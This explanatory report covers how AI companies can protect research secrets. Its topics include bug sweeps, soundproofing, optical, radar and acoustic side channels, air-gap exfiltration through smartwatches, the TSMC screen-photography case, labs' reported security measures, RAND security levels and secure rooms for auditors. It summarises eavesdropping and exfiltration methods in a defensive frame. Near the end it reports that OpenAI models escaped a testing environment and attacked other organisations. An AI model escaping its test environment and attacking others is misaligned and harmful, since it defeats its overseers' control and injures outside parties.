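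Anyone who finds a suspicious device should avoid reacting aloud. They can end the meeting on an ordinary pretext, lock the room and report the find from elsewhere. The device should usually stay plugged in until a specialist arrives, because an encrypted recorder may hold its key only in working memory and lose it when the power is cut. Leaving the device untouched also preserves fingerprints, and the person who planted it may return.

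### Equipment that belongs in the room

Some of the best microphones in a meeting room belong to the company. A sweep team will recognise them as legitimate and leave them in place, so the organiser has to decide which ones the meeting needs.

Many televisions have a microphone for voice commands, a wireless connection and several powered USB ports. A plain monitor with no network connection is safer for a sensitive room. The company can block the monitor's unused ports and mount it so that people can see the back. Some remote controls also contain microphones, so the remote should stay outside with the phones.

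Conference microphones are a bigger problem, since they are designed to pick up quiet voices from every seat. On many systems, software controls both the mute function and the light that shows it. If everyone is attending in person, the organiser should unplug the system or, preferably, use a room without one. If somebody has to dial in, the company probably hasn't searched the room they are calling from.

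Laptops have microphones, cameras, storage and radios, so a device policy that bans watches but allows laptops achieves little. Most reviews need only one computer to show slides. The company can keep one for this purpose, with its network turned off and its microphone physically disconnected, and everyone else can use paper.

AI note-taking tools can join a video call as an extra participant or run quietly on one person's computer. They turn the conversation into a searchable transcript, often on another company's servers, and may email it to everyone invited. In 2024 an engineer named Alex Bilzerian said that Otter, one such tool, had sent him the transcript of a video call with investors, including hours of private conversation after he had left. By his account, the tool had kept recording and shared the transcript automatically, without anyone attacking it.

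A transcript is also much easier to steal and use than a recording. The file is far smaller, and a thief can find the useful parts without listening to the whole conversation. If the allegation about Alfozan's sorted transcripts is true, one person with ordinary AI tools could process dozens of stolen conversations in his spare time.

For sensitive meetings, the company should turn off recording, transcription and automatic summaries on the calendar entry for the whole organisation, rather than rely on each guest to do it. The organiser should remove any participant nobody can identify from the call. One person can write minutes by hand, covering only decisions and tasks, and store them with the project's other papers. Transcription tools that run entirely on one computer don't send the audio to a supplier, but they still create a transcript that somebody could copy.

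### Keeping speech inside the walls

The standard measure of soundproofing is sound transmission class, or STC. A laboratory plays sound on one side of a wall, door or window and measures how much reaches the other side in 16 frequency bands between 125 and 4,000 Hz. It then fits a standard curve to the results to get a single number. A higher number means less sound gets through. A simple office partition, with one sheet of plasterboard on each side of a metal frame, rates in the 30s.

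ODNI's 2021 technical specifications for US SCIFs require at least STC 45 for the outer boundary, so someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Conference rooms and areas where equipment amplifies sound need at least STC 50, which makes even very loud sounds faint or inaudible. The 2025 update focused on other protections, so these values probably still apply.

Attenuation in decibels makes the basic calculation easy. If people speak at 65 dB and the wall provides 50 dB of attenuation, the speech reaches the other side at about:

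65 − 50 = 15 dB

Background noise in a quiet office is perhaps 35 dB, which by a rough estimate would keep anyone in the next room from hearing the meeting. However, walls block high sounds better than low ones, and walls in real buildings tend to perform several decibels worse than laboratory samples.

The calculation changes completely if there is a hole. Suppose that an opening takes up 1 percent of the wall's area and lets all the sound that hits it through, while the other 99 percent still provides 50 dB. The attenuation of the whole wall is then:

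−10 × log10(0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10^−5) ≈ 20 dB

If a hole takes up 1 percent of the wall, speech reaches the other side at about 45 dB, which is easy to follow in a quiet corridor. On a wall of 10 square metres, a hole that size is an air vent about 32 cm square. Raising the sound reduction of the rest of the wall from 50 to 60 dB would make almost no difference, because nearly all the sound comes through the hole. Even a 1 cm gap under a 90 cm door, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the same wall, would limit the wall's sound reduction to about 30 dB.

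The money should therefore go on sealing leaks before improving the walls. A solid door with seals on all four sides is often the biggest improvement. The space above the ceiling tiles comes next, because many office partitions stop at the tiles and sound passes over them into the neighbouring room. Air ducts need bends and an absorbent lining. Sockets fitted back to back in a wall leave a small hole that a builder can fill.

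If rebuilding is impractical, the company can add masking noise. Small loudspeakers play a steady hiss outside the door, in the ducts and above the ceiling, so that any speech that leaks out is quieter than the noise. The noise should stay outside the room because people who can hear it will talk louder. Masking works well against someone standing in the corridor, but it is less reliable against several microphones and good software, which can remove some of the noise afterwards.

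A company can test the soundproofing without special equipment. Someone plays recorded speech in the room at the volume of a lively discussion while a colleague listens at the door, the vents and the walls of neighbouring rooms, including those above and below. The test should happen in the evening, when leaks are easiest to hear because the air conditioning and the office are quiet.

### Recovering speech from outside

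An eavesdropper can recover speech by measuring the vibrations it causes in nearby objects. The oldest practical tool for this is the laser microphone, which bounces a beam off a window and detects tiny movements of the glass. It needs a clear view of the window and a position from which to catch the reflection. Closing the blinds on the inside does not stop it, because the beam reflects off the glass.

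Researchers have since recovered speech from other things in a room. In *The Visual Microphone* (2014), Davis and colleagues used high-speed video of a crisp packet. Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used a telescope and a light sensor. They measured the flicker of a vibrating desk-lamp bulb in *Lamphone* (2022) and light reflected from shiny objects, such as a drinks can, in *The Little Seal Bug* (2022). In *Glowworm* (2021), they measured the brightness of a loudspeaker's power light, which follows the sound because the light dims very slightly as the speaker draws current.

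Radar and computer mice can also be used to eavesdrop. In *mmWave-Whisper*, Basak and colleagues (2024) pointed a radar at a phone during a call to pick up the vibrations of its earpiece, and transcribed them with speech-recognition software. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (Fakih et al., 2025) showed that the sensor in a high-performance optical mouse can detect the vibrations of the desk it rests on.

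| Target | Distance and conditions | Result | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp packet | About 4.5 metres, through soundproof glass | Intelligible speech | Close the blinds |
| Desk-lamp bulb | 35 metres, sound at the level of a video call | Fair intelligibility | Close the blinds |
| Shiny objects | Up to 35 metres, speech at 75 dB | Fair to excellent intelligibility | Close the blinds, clear the table |
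| Loudspeaker's power light | 15 to 35 metres | Good at 15 metres, fair at 35 | Cover the light or remove the speaker |
| Phone earpiece, by radar | 25 to 125 cm | About 45 percent of words correct | Keep phones out |
| Optical mouse | On the desk, with software on the computer collecting its data | About 42 to 61 percent recognition accuracy | Keep mice out |

The optical results are impressive, but they overstate what an attacker could do in practice. The test with shiny objects used sound at 75 dB, which has ten times the power of ordinary speech at 65 dB. The attacker also needs a line of sight to a suitable object close to the person speaking. Opaque blinds block all four optical methods in the table, but not a laser aimed at the window. A room without outside windows stops both kinds of attack, and most office buildings have one. If the meeting has to take place in a room with outside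 windows, small vibrating devices on the panes can mask the speech with noise.

The radar attack threatens phone calls more than meetings, because it needs a phone held to an ear within just over a metre of the radar. The mouse attack requires someone who can already run software on the computer and would normally prefer to use the laptop's own microphone. It matters mainly where somebody has removed the microphone and assumed that the computer could no longer pick up sound.

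For most companies, all of this is a smaller risk than a recorder hidden in the room. A recorder picks up every word clearly, needs no view through a window and costs far less than a telescope and a team of signal-processing experts. The twelve researchers meeting on Wednesday should choose an interior room with a well-sealed door, unplug the conference system, ban note-taking tools and have someone check behind the television. They need a professional sweep only if they have a specific reason to suspect a bug.

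Friday's briefing on the software flaw should take place in a windowless room rated STC 50 that has been swept for recorders, with someone watching the door from the end of the sweep until the meeting starts. If the flaw came to light that morning and there is no time for a sweep, the organiser can choose a room at random and tell people where it is only when they arrive. If the building has 20 suitable rooms and one is bugged, the chance of picking it is 5 percent.

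## Keeping phones and watches away from sensitive computers

The day after Wednesday's review, the researchers return to their desks to build the training method they discussed. Their screens show code, notes and test results that reveal far more about the method than anyone said aloud, and their phones are lying next to the keyboards. If the company bans phones from the meeting but not from these desks, it protects the spoken summary and leaves the details exposed. Laboratories with prototype hardware and server rooms that hold model weights need the same attention.

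Leaving phones switched on at desks during a meeting is still sensible if only ordinary work happens at those desks. If secrets appear on the screens there, the phones should go into lockers outside the area, still switched on.

### Photographing a screen

The simplest way to copy something from a computer is to photograph the screen. This takes about a second and no technical skill, and it works on a machine with no network connection. Software that blocks downloads, printing and screenshots does not prevent it. The computer may record that someone opened a file, but it cannot record that they photographed the screen.

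Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, lost details of its 2-nanometre manufacturing process when a former engineer photographed files on employees' screens. The engineer, Chen Li-ming, had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment. According to the court's summary of the facts, reported in Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*, Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in August 2023. Wu opened a file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025 Chen did much the same at the home of another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who had opened the file over a remote connection. A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to reach other files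 and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of them.

The pictures included trade secrets about the equipment that etches 2-nanometre chips. Prosecutors said Chen wanted Tokyo Electron to improve its machines and win more of TSMC's orders (Taipei Times, 2026).

TSMC went to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors said its internal monitoring had detected "abnormal access" to confidential files, t.media reports. Chang Chung-hsin (2026), in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, a legal analysis of the case, notes that TSMC has never disclosed exactly what it noticed. Press accounts that Chang cites describe a system that logs who opens which file, from where and for how long, and raises an alert if someone clicks through pages at an unnaturally steady pace. According to one account, Chen photographed more than 400 screens at home while he still worked for TSMC, in sessions of about three minutes to avoid an alarm. According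 to another, he was in a Starbucks near the science park, where security cameras caught him. Neither account appears in Domino Theory's report of the court's findings, so the details of both may be wrong.

TSMC's logs were also useful as evidence. In a detention order of March 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court listed account and monitoring records among the evidence against Chen Wei-chieh. He had replaced his phone and work computer soon after learning of the investigation, but the company still had its records.

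On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. The court could suspend the fine if the company paid the same total to TSMC and the treasury. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming. Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak* reports that the court took into account that Tokyo Electron was a supplier rather than a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final.

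TSMC's monitoring eventually worked, but the company's complaint came 23 months after the photographs were taken in the meeting room. Wednesday's training method would have lost most of its value after that long. A rule against phones wherever staff open confidential files would probably have prevented the 2023 photographs, if it covered visitor rooms as well as laboratories.

The same rule should cover printed papers. Focus Taiwan's *Former Army sergeant gets 12 years in prison for leaking military secrets* describes a soldier in debt who photographed classified documents with his phone and sold them for cash or cryptocurrency.

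### Working from home

Rules inside TSMC's buildings could not have prevented the photographs taken at Ko's house. Remote access lets people open company files in rooms where nobody checks for phones and where visitors or family may be able to see the screen.

In a separate case in 2026, TSMC told the same court that it strictly controlled remote connections from work computers to its servers. Such controls can keep strangers out, but an authorised employee on an authorised laptop can still turn the screen towards a guest. Software that detects phones through the laptop's webcam is intrusive, and it can't detect a phone held behind the screen.

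The reliable control is for the company to decide which files staff can open remotely. They can answer email and do routine work from home, but the code for an unpublished training method opens only on office computers. If someone needs a sensitive document elsewhere, the company can limit how many pages they can open and display their name and the time across each one. A thief can retype the text without the name, but this takes effort, and a photograph of the screen would show whose account displayed the page.

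Names and logs are only useful if only one person uses each account. Chen Wei-chieh borrowed a colleague's password, which would have made his activity look like the colleague's. A physical security key, which the user must plug in or tap to log in, makes casual borrowing harder.

### Listening to a keyboard

A phone beside a laptop can also pick up what someone is typing, because each key makes a slightly different sound. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad tested this in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (2023). They placed an iPhone 13 mini 17 cm from a 16-inch MacBook Pro and pressed each of 36 letter and number keys 25 times. They turned the sounds into images and trained an image-recognition model to tell the keys apart. On presses held back from training, the model identified the right key 95 percent of the time. With sound recorded through the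 video-calling program Zoom, accuracy was 93 percent.

These figures are for single keys. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole 12-character password right at the first attempt is:

0.95^12 ≈ 54% from the phone, and 0.93^12 ≈ 42% from the video call

An attacker who can try several likely versions would do better. But the researchers trained and tested the model on the same laptop, used separate key presses rather than continuous typing, and left out capital letters and symbols.

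Accuracy drops under more realistic conditions. In *Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards Based on Typing Patterns* (2024), Taheritajar and Rahaeimehr recorded 20 people typing naturally, with background noise. Their method used each person's typing rhythm and an English dictionary, and it needed earlier samples of the target's typing. It succeeded 43 percent of the time on average, ranging from 15 to 85 percent across individuals.

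Language models can correct some of the misheard letters in noisy recordings of typing, as Park, Ayati and Cai (2025) did in *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models*. This works because a wrong letter in a sentence usually produces something that isn't a word. A random password contains no such clues, so ordinary notes about a training method may be easier to recover than the password that protects them.

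Distance helps a good deal. In open space, moving the phone from 17 cm to 3 metres weakens the sound by:

20 × log10(3 / 0.17) ≈ 25 dB

Echoes reduce the benefit of distance indoors, so it is better to keep devices in a locker in another room. Distance doesn't help on video calls, because the laptop's own microphone picks up the typing. People should mute themselves before typing anything sensitive, and let a password manager fill in passwords so there are no keystrokes to hear.

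### Signals from an air-gapped computer

An air-gapped computer has no network connection to less trusted systems. Malware on it can't send data over the internet, but it can make the hardware produce sound, light, radio noise or a magnetic field, and vary that signal to encode data. A nearby phone or watch running the attacker's software can pick up the signal and upload the data once it has a connection. MAGNETO worked this way, and its signal reached a phone inside a Faraday bag.

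Equipment also produces emanations, which are unintended signals that reveal what it is processing. Governments call protection against them TEMPEST. Picking up emanations doesn't require malware on the computer, but it usually requires a better receiver than a phone has.

In *SmartAttack* (2025), Mordechai Guri, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University, tested whether smartwatches could receive data from an infected computer. The computer played tones between 18 and 22 kilohertz, too high for most adults to hear, and the watch's microphone picked them up. The signal carried more than 6 metres, at up to 50 bits per second. The wearer's body and the angle of the wrist affected reception, so it may be worse in normal use. But people wear watches all day, which gives an attacker many chances.

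The attack only works if someone has already infected both the computer and the watch. Infecting a computer with no network connection takes a contaminated USB stick, tampered hardware or an insider, and an attacker with that kind of access often has an easier way to get the data out. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, ESET, 2021) examined 17 sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives to move data. Securing USB ports is therefore a higher priority than keeping watches away.

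### Which secrets a device can carry away

At 50 bits per second, the time needed depends entirely on the size of the secret:

256-bit key: 256 / 50 ≈ 5 seconds

One-terabyte weight file: (8 × 10^12) / 50 = 1.6 × 10^11 seconds, or about 5,000 years

The table adds some secrets of intermediate size and compares the watch with a phone camera. Its assumptions are 3,000 characters per screen, one byte per character, and an average of 40 characters per line of code.

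| Secret | Size | Time at 50 bits per second | Photographs of a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 5 seconds | 1 |
| A technique in two sentences | 300 bytes | 48 seconds | 1 |
| Transcript of half an hour's talk | 30 kilobytes | 80 minutes | 10 |
| 30,000 lines of code | 1.2 megabytes | 53 hours | 400 |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 5,000 years | 330 million |

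A camera copies anything longer than a few sentences much faster than the watch does. The 400 photographs the press reported in the TSMC case would be enough to capture a substantial piece of software. But even at one picture a second, day and night, photographing a terabyte would take more than ten years. Sending it by a hidden signal a hundred times faster than Guri's would take 50 years.

Personal devices near a computer mainly threaten keys, passwords, algorithmic insights and code. They threaten weights indirectly, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy could unlock it with a stolen key. Keeping keys inside dedicated hardware that never displays or releases them reduces this risk.

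This conclusion assumes that nobody can connect the device to the computer. A 10-gigabit-per-second USB connection could in theory copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes, and some phones can store that much. A computer that can join a phone's wireless hotspot could send the same amount of data over the mobile network in about two days at 50 megabits per second. Blocking these connections protects model weights more than any rule about where people put their watches.

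### Rules for each kind of room

The right rule depends on what people can see and touch in the room.

| Place | Personal devices | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desks | Allowed, but never connected to work computers | Screens face away from windows and visitors |
| Desks for secret research | In lockers outside the area | No remote access to the most sensitive files, alerts for unusual viewing |
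| Laboratories | In lockers outside | A company camera for any photographs the work requires |
| Server rooms | In lockers outside, including watches | Blocked ports, company tools, two people present |
| Air-gapped computers | Out of the room, with a closed door between | No speakers, wireless hardware removed |

The company should disable unused USB ports in software and also block them physically where the data is most sensitive. People often plug phones into computers just to charge them, so it should put wall chargers by the lockers. Keyboards, mice and cables should come from the company's own stock, because a cable with a hidden chip looks like any other.

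Desks should be positioned so that nobody can read a screen from the corridor, a window or a visitor's chair. In a crowded office, a privacy filter helps. This is a thin sheet that makes the screen look dark from the side. It does not stop the person at the keyboard, or a guest sitting next to them, from photographing the screen.

Some workplaces put numbered stickers over the camera lenses of visitors' phones and check them on the way out. This is reasonable for a tour of an ordinary office, but it leaves the microphone working and doesn't stop a visitor from carrying a second phone. Near secret research, it is simpler to have people leave their phones in lockers. Engineers with a good reason to photograph a whiteboard or a faulty part can use a shared company camera that stays in the area, so they don't need an exception for phones.

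**Company-owned devices.** A company can give on-call staff a phone without a camera, control its apps and inspect it without a privacy dispute. Spyware can still infect a company phone, so ownership alone doesn't justify letting it in. Server-room technicians commonly use their own phones as torches and to photograph serial numbers. They will keep asking for exceptions unless the room has a torch, a camera and a managed laptop. People who need medical devices should go through the same approval process as for meetings.

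Distance alone is a weak control for air-gapped computers, because a watch moves around with its owner and the signal in Guri's *SmartAttack* carried more than 6 metres. A separate room with a closed door is better, since walls block high-pitched sound well. If that is impossible, ten metres is a sensible minimum. Removing the computer's speakers stops the SmartAttack method, but Guri showed in *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) that malware could make an ordinary screen emit a faint signal that carried about 2 metres.

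An all-day ban is harder on staff than a ban for one meeting, so it should cover a small area. The company could put a few computers in one locked room and make the code for Wednesday's method accessible only there. Researchers would leave their phones outside while working in the room, and could keep them at their own desks the rest of the time.

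## What AI companies do and what it costs them

Some AI companies reportedly already have something like the locked room suggested for Wednesday's code. Most public information about these arrangements comes from newspapers quoting unnamed people, and several accounts below are second-hand summaries of articles in The Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times. The companies usually say only that they take security seriously and control access.

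### Company by company

The clearest report of a phone rule concerns Safe Superintelligence, a small company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Israel Hayom (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal account that relies on one unnamed person, reports that job candidates must put their phones in a Faraday cage before entering the offices. At the time, the company had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn. The rule protects conversations only if the cage is out of earshot of the interview. It is unclear from the account whether employees also give up their phones before discussing research.

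It is harder to establish whether AI researchers have private agreements to take out their phone batteries or leave their phones outside the room. Informal habits like these are seldom reported, and there is too little public evidence to show how common they are.

OpenAI tightened access to its offices in 2025. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the company installed fingerprint scanners and limited who could know about sensitive projects and where they could discuss them. OpenAI called these limits "information tenting". Wilkins also describes "security airlocks" like those in industrial cleanrooms, which may be a garbled reference to the air-gapped computers in the headline.

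By November 2026, OpenAI had closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it kept private meeting rooms in a different area from public ones, with different access rules. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Financial Times for these details. Fingerprint scanners keep strangers out but would not stop an employee from hiding a recorder in a meeting room, as prosecutors allege happened in September 2026.

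The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarises The Wall Street Journal, reports that workers at top AI labs must use privacy screens on public transport and wipe office whiteboards so that nothing leaks through the cleaning staff. It does not say which labs have these rules, though it names OpenAI as one that gives counterintelligence training. The article gets the name and age of the accused OpenAI engineer wrong, so its other details may also be unreliable.

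Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The restriction keeps most Meta employees away from the lab's whiteboards and conversations, regardless of what the people inside do with their phones.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In a filing with US financial regulators before its stock market listing in November 2026, it said it expected people to keep applying for jobs "under false identities". The Korea Daily reports that several employees must authorise access to core datasets. None of these measures concerns what people may carry into a meeting.

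Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in employees' activity and document access logs, according to The Korea Daily. Like the monitoring at TSMC, it may pick up unusual access to files, but it cannot detect an engineer describing a technique to a friend over dinner.

| Company | Measure | Who says so | What the account leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
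| Safe Superintelligence | Job candidates' phones go into a Faraday cage | Press, from one unnamed person | Whether staff follow the same rule |
| OpenAI | Fingerprint scanners, restricted project areas, separate meeting areas | Press | Whether phones stay outside these areas |
| Meta | Lab building closed to other staff | Press | Whether there is a device rule inside |
| Anthropic | Vetting, access controls, insider monitoring | The company | What rules apply in meeting rooms |
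| Anthropic | Several people authorise access to core datasets | Press | Whether the same applies to research notes |
| Google | Automated monitoring of staff activity | Press | What protects spoken secrets |

### Measured against RAND's levels

RAND's five insight security levels were designed for comparisons like this. For each level, the table shows the main office, device and working-life measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, beside similar reported practices.

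| Level | Offices and devices | Working life | Similar reported practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Macros (small programs inside documents) off by default, attack-detection software on key devices | No new measures | |
| 2 | Secure disposal of hardware and papers | Teams learn only what they need; staff can report wrongdoing safely | OpenAI's limits on project access |
| 3 | No personal devices for research work, clean desks, no view in through windows | Screening of new hires, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Wiped whiteboards, Anthropic's vetting, Google's Facade |
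| 4 | Phones outside research areas, no wireless internet, soundproofing and radio shielding, biometric locks for high-risk areas | Remote work only from approved places, travel rules, checks on leaving | OpenAI's fingerprint scanners, privacy screens, and in part the Safe Superintelligence cage |
| 5 | Isolated buildings with the highest tier of physical protection | No remote work on the insights, travel restrictions, living quarters on site | None of the measures above |

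Several companies have a measure from level 4, but that alone does not put them at level 4, because each level includes everything below it. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that it kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects they had no part in. If so, OpenAI had fingerprint scanners, a level 4 measure, but did not meet level 2's rule of sharing research only with the teams that need it.

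OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain all its code, critical details of its models or the model weights.

*Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading labs were finishing level 2 of RAND's older scale for model weight security and moving firmly into level 3, with perhaps some level 4 work at the most advanced. The speaker stressed that nobody states this publicly. The estimate fits the table fairly well.

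Security practices have probably improved since The Washington Times (2024) interviewed Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Gladstone had spoken to people inside the leading labs and found that researchers were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. A security official at one lab reportedly was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared. That is weak evidence against theft, since a thief has good reason to hide what they stole. Gladstone did not name the lab, and the State Department, which coordinated the study, did not endorse the findings.

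RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a newer proposal for level 5, covers only part of the problem. It describes data centers that would run finished models and protect them against the most capable states. Data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, would separate parts of the system, and engineers would verify critical components mathematically. RAND considers the technology ready. But the data centers would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

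RAND pointed out in its 2024 study of model weights that most commercial models need to be online all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Research is even harder to do in an isolated building, because researchers constantly change their software and explain their ideas to one another. The design would do little for the twelve people in Wednesday's review.

Government requirements could add to this. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under a White House accord with six AI companies. It is unclear whether they will cover meeting rooms or personal devices.

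### Bringing auditors to the model

Outside auditors need close access to a model to test it thoroughly, but a company that sends them a copy may lose control of the model. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose bringing the auditors to the model instead, in a SCIF or a similar secure reading room.

Volkov and colleagues start from two leaks. In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received it. Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the web forum 4chan a week after its announcement. Neither leak came from an audit, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge, but sharing a model with an auditor creates much the same risk.

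A company can avoid the risk by letting auditors send the model questions over the internet and read the answers. Volkov and colleagues argue that such audits are poor. Testers who see only answers cannot reliably find the inputs that make a model misbehave, and they can hardly study its internal workings. In a secure room, auditors could have full access to the weights. They would hand over their phones and bags at the door and could not take papers or storage devices out. Staff would regularly search for anything left behind.

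Secure rooms also use old, well-understood technology, whereas the cryptography that would make remote access equally safe does not yet work for the largest models. Secure rooms at universities could let academics study models that companies would never send them.

Volkov and colleagues identify two costs, which are building and maintaining the room and the inconvenience of working there. They believe the idea could easily be cost-effective in cities with many AI companies, but they leave the calculation for later. They also ask, without answering, whether auditors' productivity would fall by 20 percent, by half or by nine-tenths. For an audit that takes 10 weeks in an ordinary office, the three possibilities mean:

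10 / 0.8 = 12.5 weeks, 10 / 0.5 = 20 weeks, or 10 / 0.1 = 100 weeks

Most companies could tolerate the first. The last would probably finish after the company had replaced the model, so someone should run a trial audit before building many rooms.

A SCIF also protects weights much better than ideas, because an auditor who learns a two-sentence training technique will still know it after leaving. The company can reduce this risk by showing auditors the finished model without the training recipe, unless the audit depends on the recipe.

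If the company searches the auditors' notes at the door, it could remove findings it dislikes as well as secrets. Both sides should agree beforehand on who checks the notes and on someone outside the company to settle disputes.

Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, a laptop that has no usable ports and connects only to the company's research system. This makes copying the weights very slow, but an auditor working at home could still photograph the screen. To protect secret techniques, the laptop still needs to be used in a room without phones.

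### Speed against security

Employees at OpenAI had been complaining about its security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the five people told Reuters. Staff warned top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The size and disorder of the shared code repository may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

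Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In August, according to one person, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that is right, the slowdown that managers had reportedly tried to avoid happened anyway and was more concentrated.

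Gladstone's Edouard Harris rejected the argument for speed, telling The Washington Times that labs' fear of falling behind China was "an illusion" because thieves routinely steal what American labs develop. The article offers no proof that theft is routine, but the logic is sound, since a company gains little from moving fast if a rival can copy its methods a few weeks later.

Whether a rule is worth the delay depends on how much time it costs, how much time a thief would gain and how far the rule lowers the chance of theft. If a month of delay does the company about as much harm as a month's gain for a rival, the rule pays for itself when:

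reduction in the chance of theft > months lost / months the rival would gain

Suppose Wednesday's method would save a rival three months of work, and full level 4 security slows the company by 5 percent. That is a delay of 0.6 months over a year, so the rules would have to lower the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points to offset it. Leaving phones outside the weekly review takes each researcher about 3 hours and 20 minutes a year, or roughly 0.2 percent of working time. Lowering the chance of theft by less than one percentage point would be enough to offset the resulting delay of about 0.02 months.

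The 5 percent and the three months are invented, but quite different guesses would still leave a gap between the two results. The argument about speed is a strong objection to shielded buildings and travel bans, but a very weak one to a row of lockers.

RAND's experts also argued about cost. They mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular organisation's secrets were worth the expense. A company can settle that question gradually for most measures, but not for buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an isolated level 5 facility can take years to build and accredit, so a company that waits until it is certain that it needs one may start too late.

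### Separate teams and hard-to-hire researchers

Dividing researchers into closed groups limits what one dishonest person can take, but it also stops honest people from helping one another. Suppose that 48 researchers work on four secret methods, and that each person is 98 percent likely to be trustworthy, the illustrative figure from Nevo's example. If everyone knows all four methods, the chance that everyone who knows a given method is trustworthy is:

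0.98^48 ≈ 38%

If the company splits them into four groups of 12, each working on one method, the chance for each method rises to:

0.98^12 ≈ 78%

The company still has the same 62 percent chance of employing at least one person it shouldn't trust, but that person now knows one method instead of four. The number of pairs of colleagues who can discuss their secret work falls by more than three-quarters, from 1,128 to 264. Many of the pairs who can no longer talk would never have had anything useful to say to each other, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would have.

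Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this a particular problem for AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret groups. A company well below level 5 can let a few senior researchers work across groups and accept that they are the people a spy would most like to recruit.

Secrecy also reduces exchange with people outside the company. Google DeepMind told members of the US Congress in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published and shared its work because of how China might use it. Publishing less keeps research from rivals, but also from academics who might find mistakes in it.

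Strict security plausibly hurts hiring, but this effect is harder to measure. At level 4, staff have to report certain relationships, let the company review what they publish, follow strict rules on foreign travel and accept limits on where they can work from home. At level 5, some might have to live on site. Wilkins notes that researchers with offers from several companies can easily choose one with fewer restrictions, and that Meta reportedly offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses as high as nine figures in 2025.

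Security rules that make researchers quit can also undermine security, because people who leave take what they know with them. A phone locker is unlikely to make anyone resign, but a travel ban that drives three researchers to a competitor may cause a bigger leak than the one it was meant to prevent.

### Reporting wrongdoing without a phone

A ban on devices can also protect managers who have something to hide. If an executive tells staff to skip a safety test, an employee in the meeting can't record the instruction or photograph the slides, and may later have no proof that it happened.

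Recent events at OpenAI give this objection some weight. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article in The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed warnings to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and attacked other organisations. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The company now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

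The employees had put their warnings in emails, which a phone ban in meetings would not have affected. If they had raised them only in such a meeting, the warnings and the reply might have gone unrecorded, especially if the minutes covered only decisions and tasks. Such brief minutes help protect secrets but make it harder to hold people accountable. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone at the meeting have an objection recorded in the minutes in their own words, along with the answer. The minutes would stay in the project's locked files, and any later change to them would be recorded.

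The ban limits employees' ability to gather evidence less than it may seem to. In California, where many AI companies have offices, recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent is generally illegal, so an employee who secretly recorded a meeting would already be taking a serious legal risk. Employees can still write down what they remember as soon as they leave the room. A dated note made the same day is weaker evidence than a recording, but investigators can compare it with the minutes and other people's notes.

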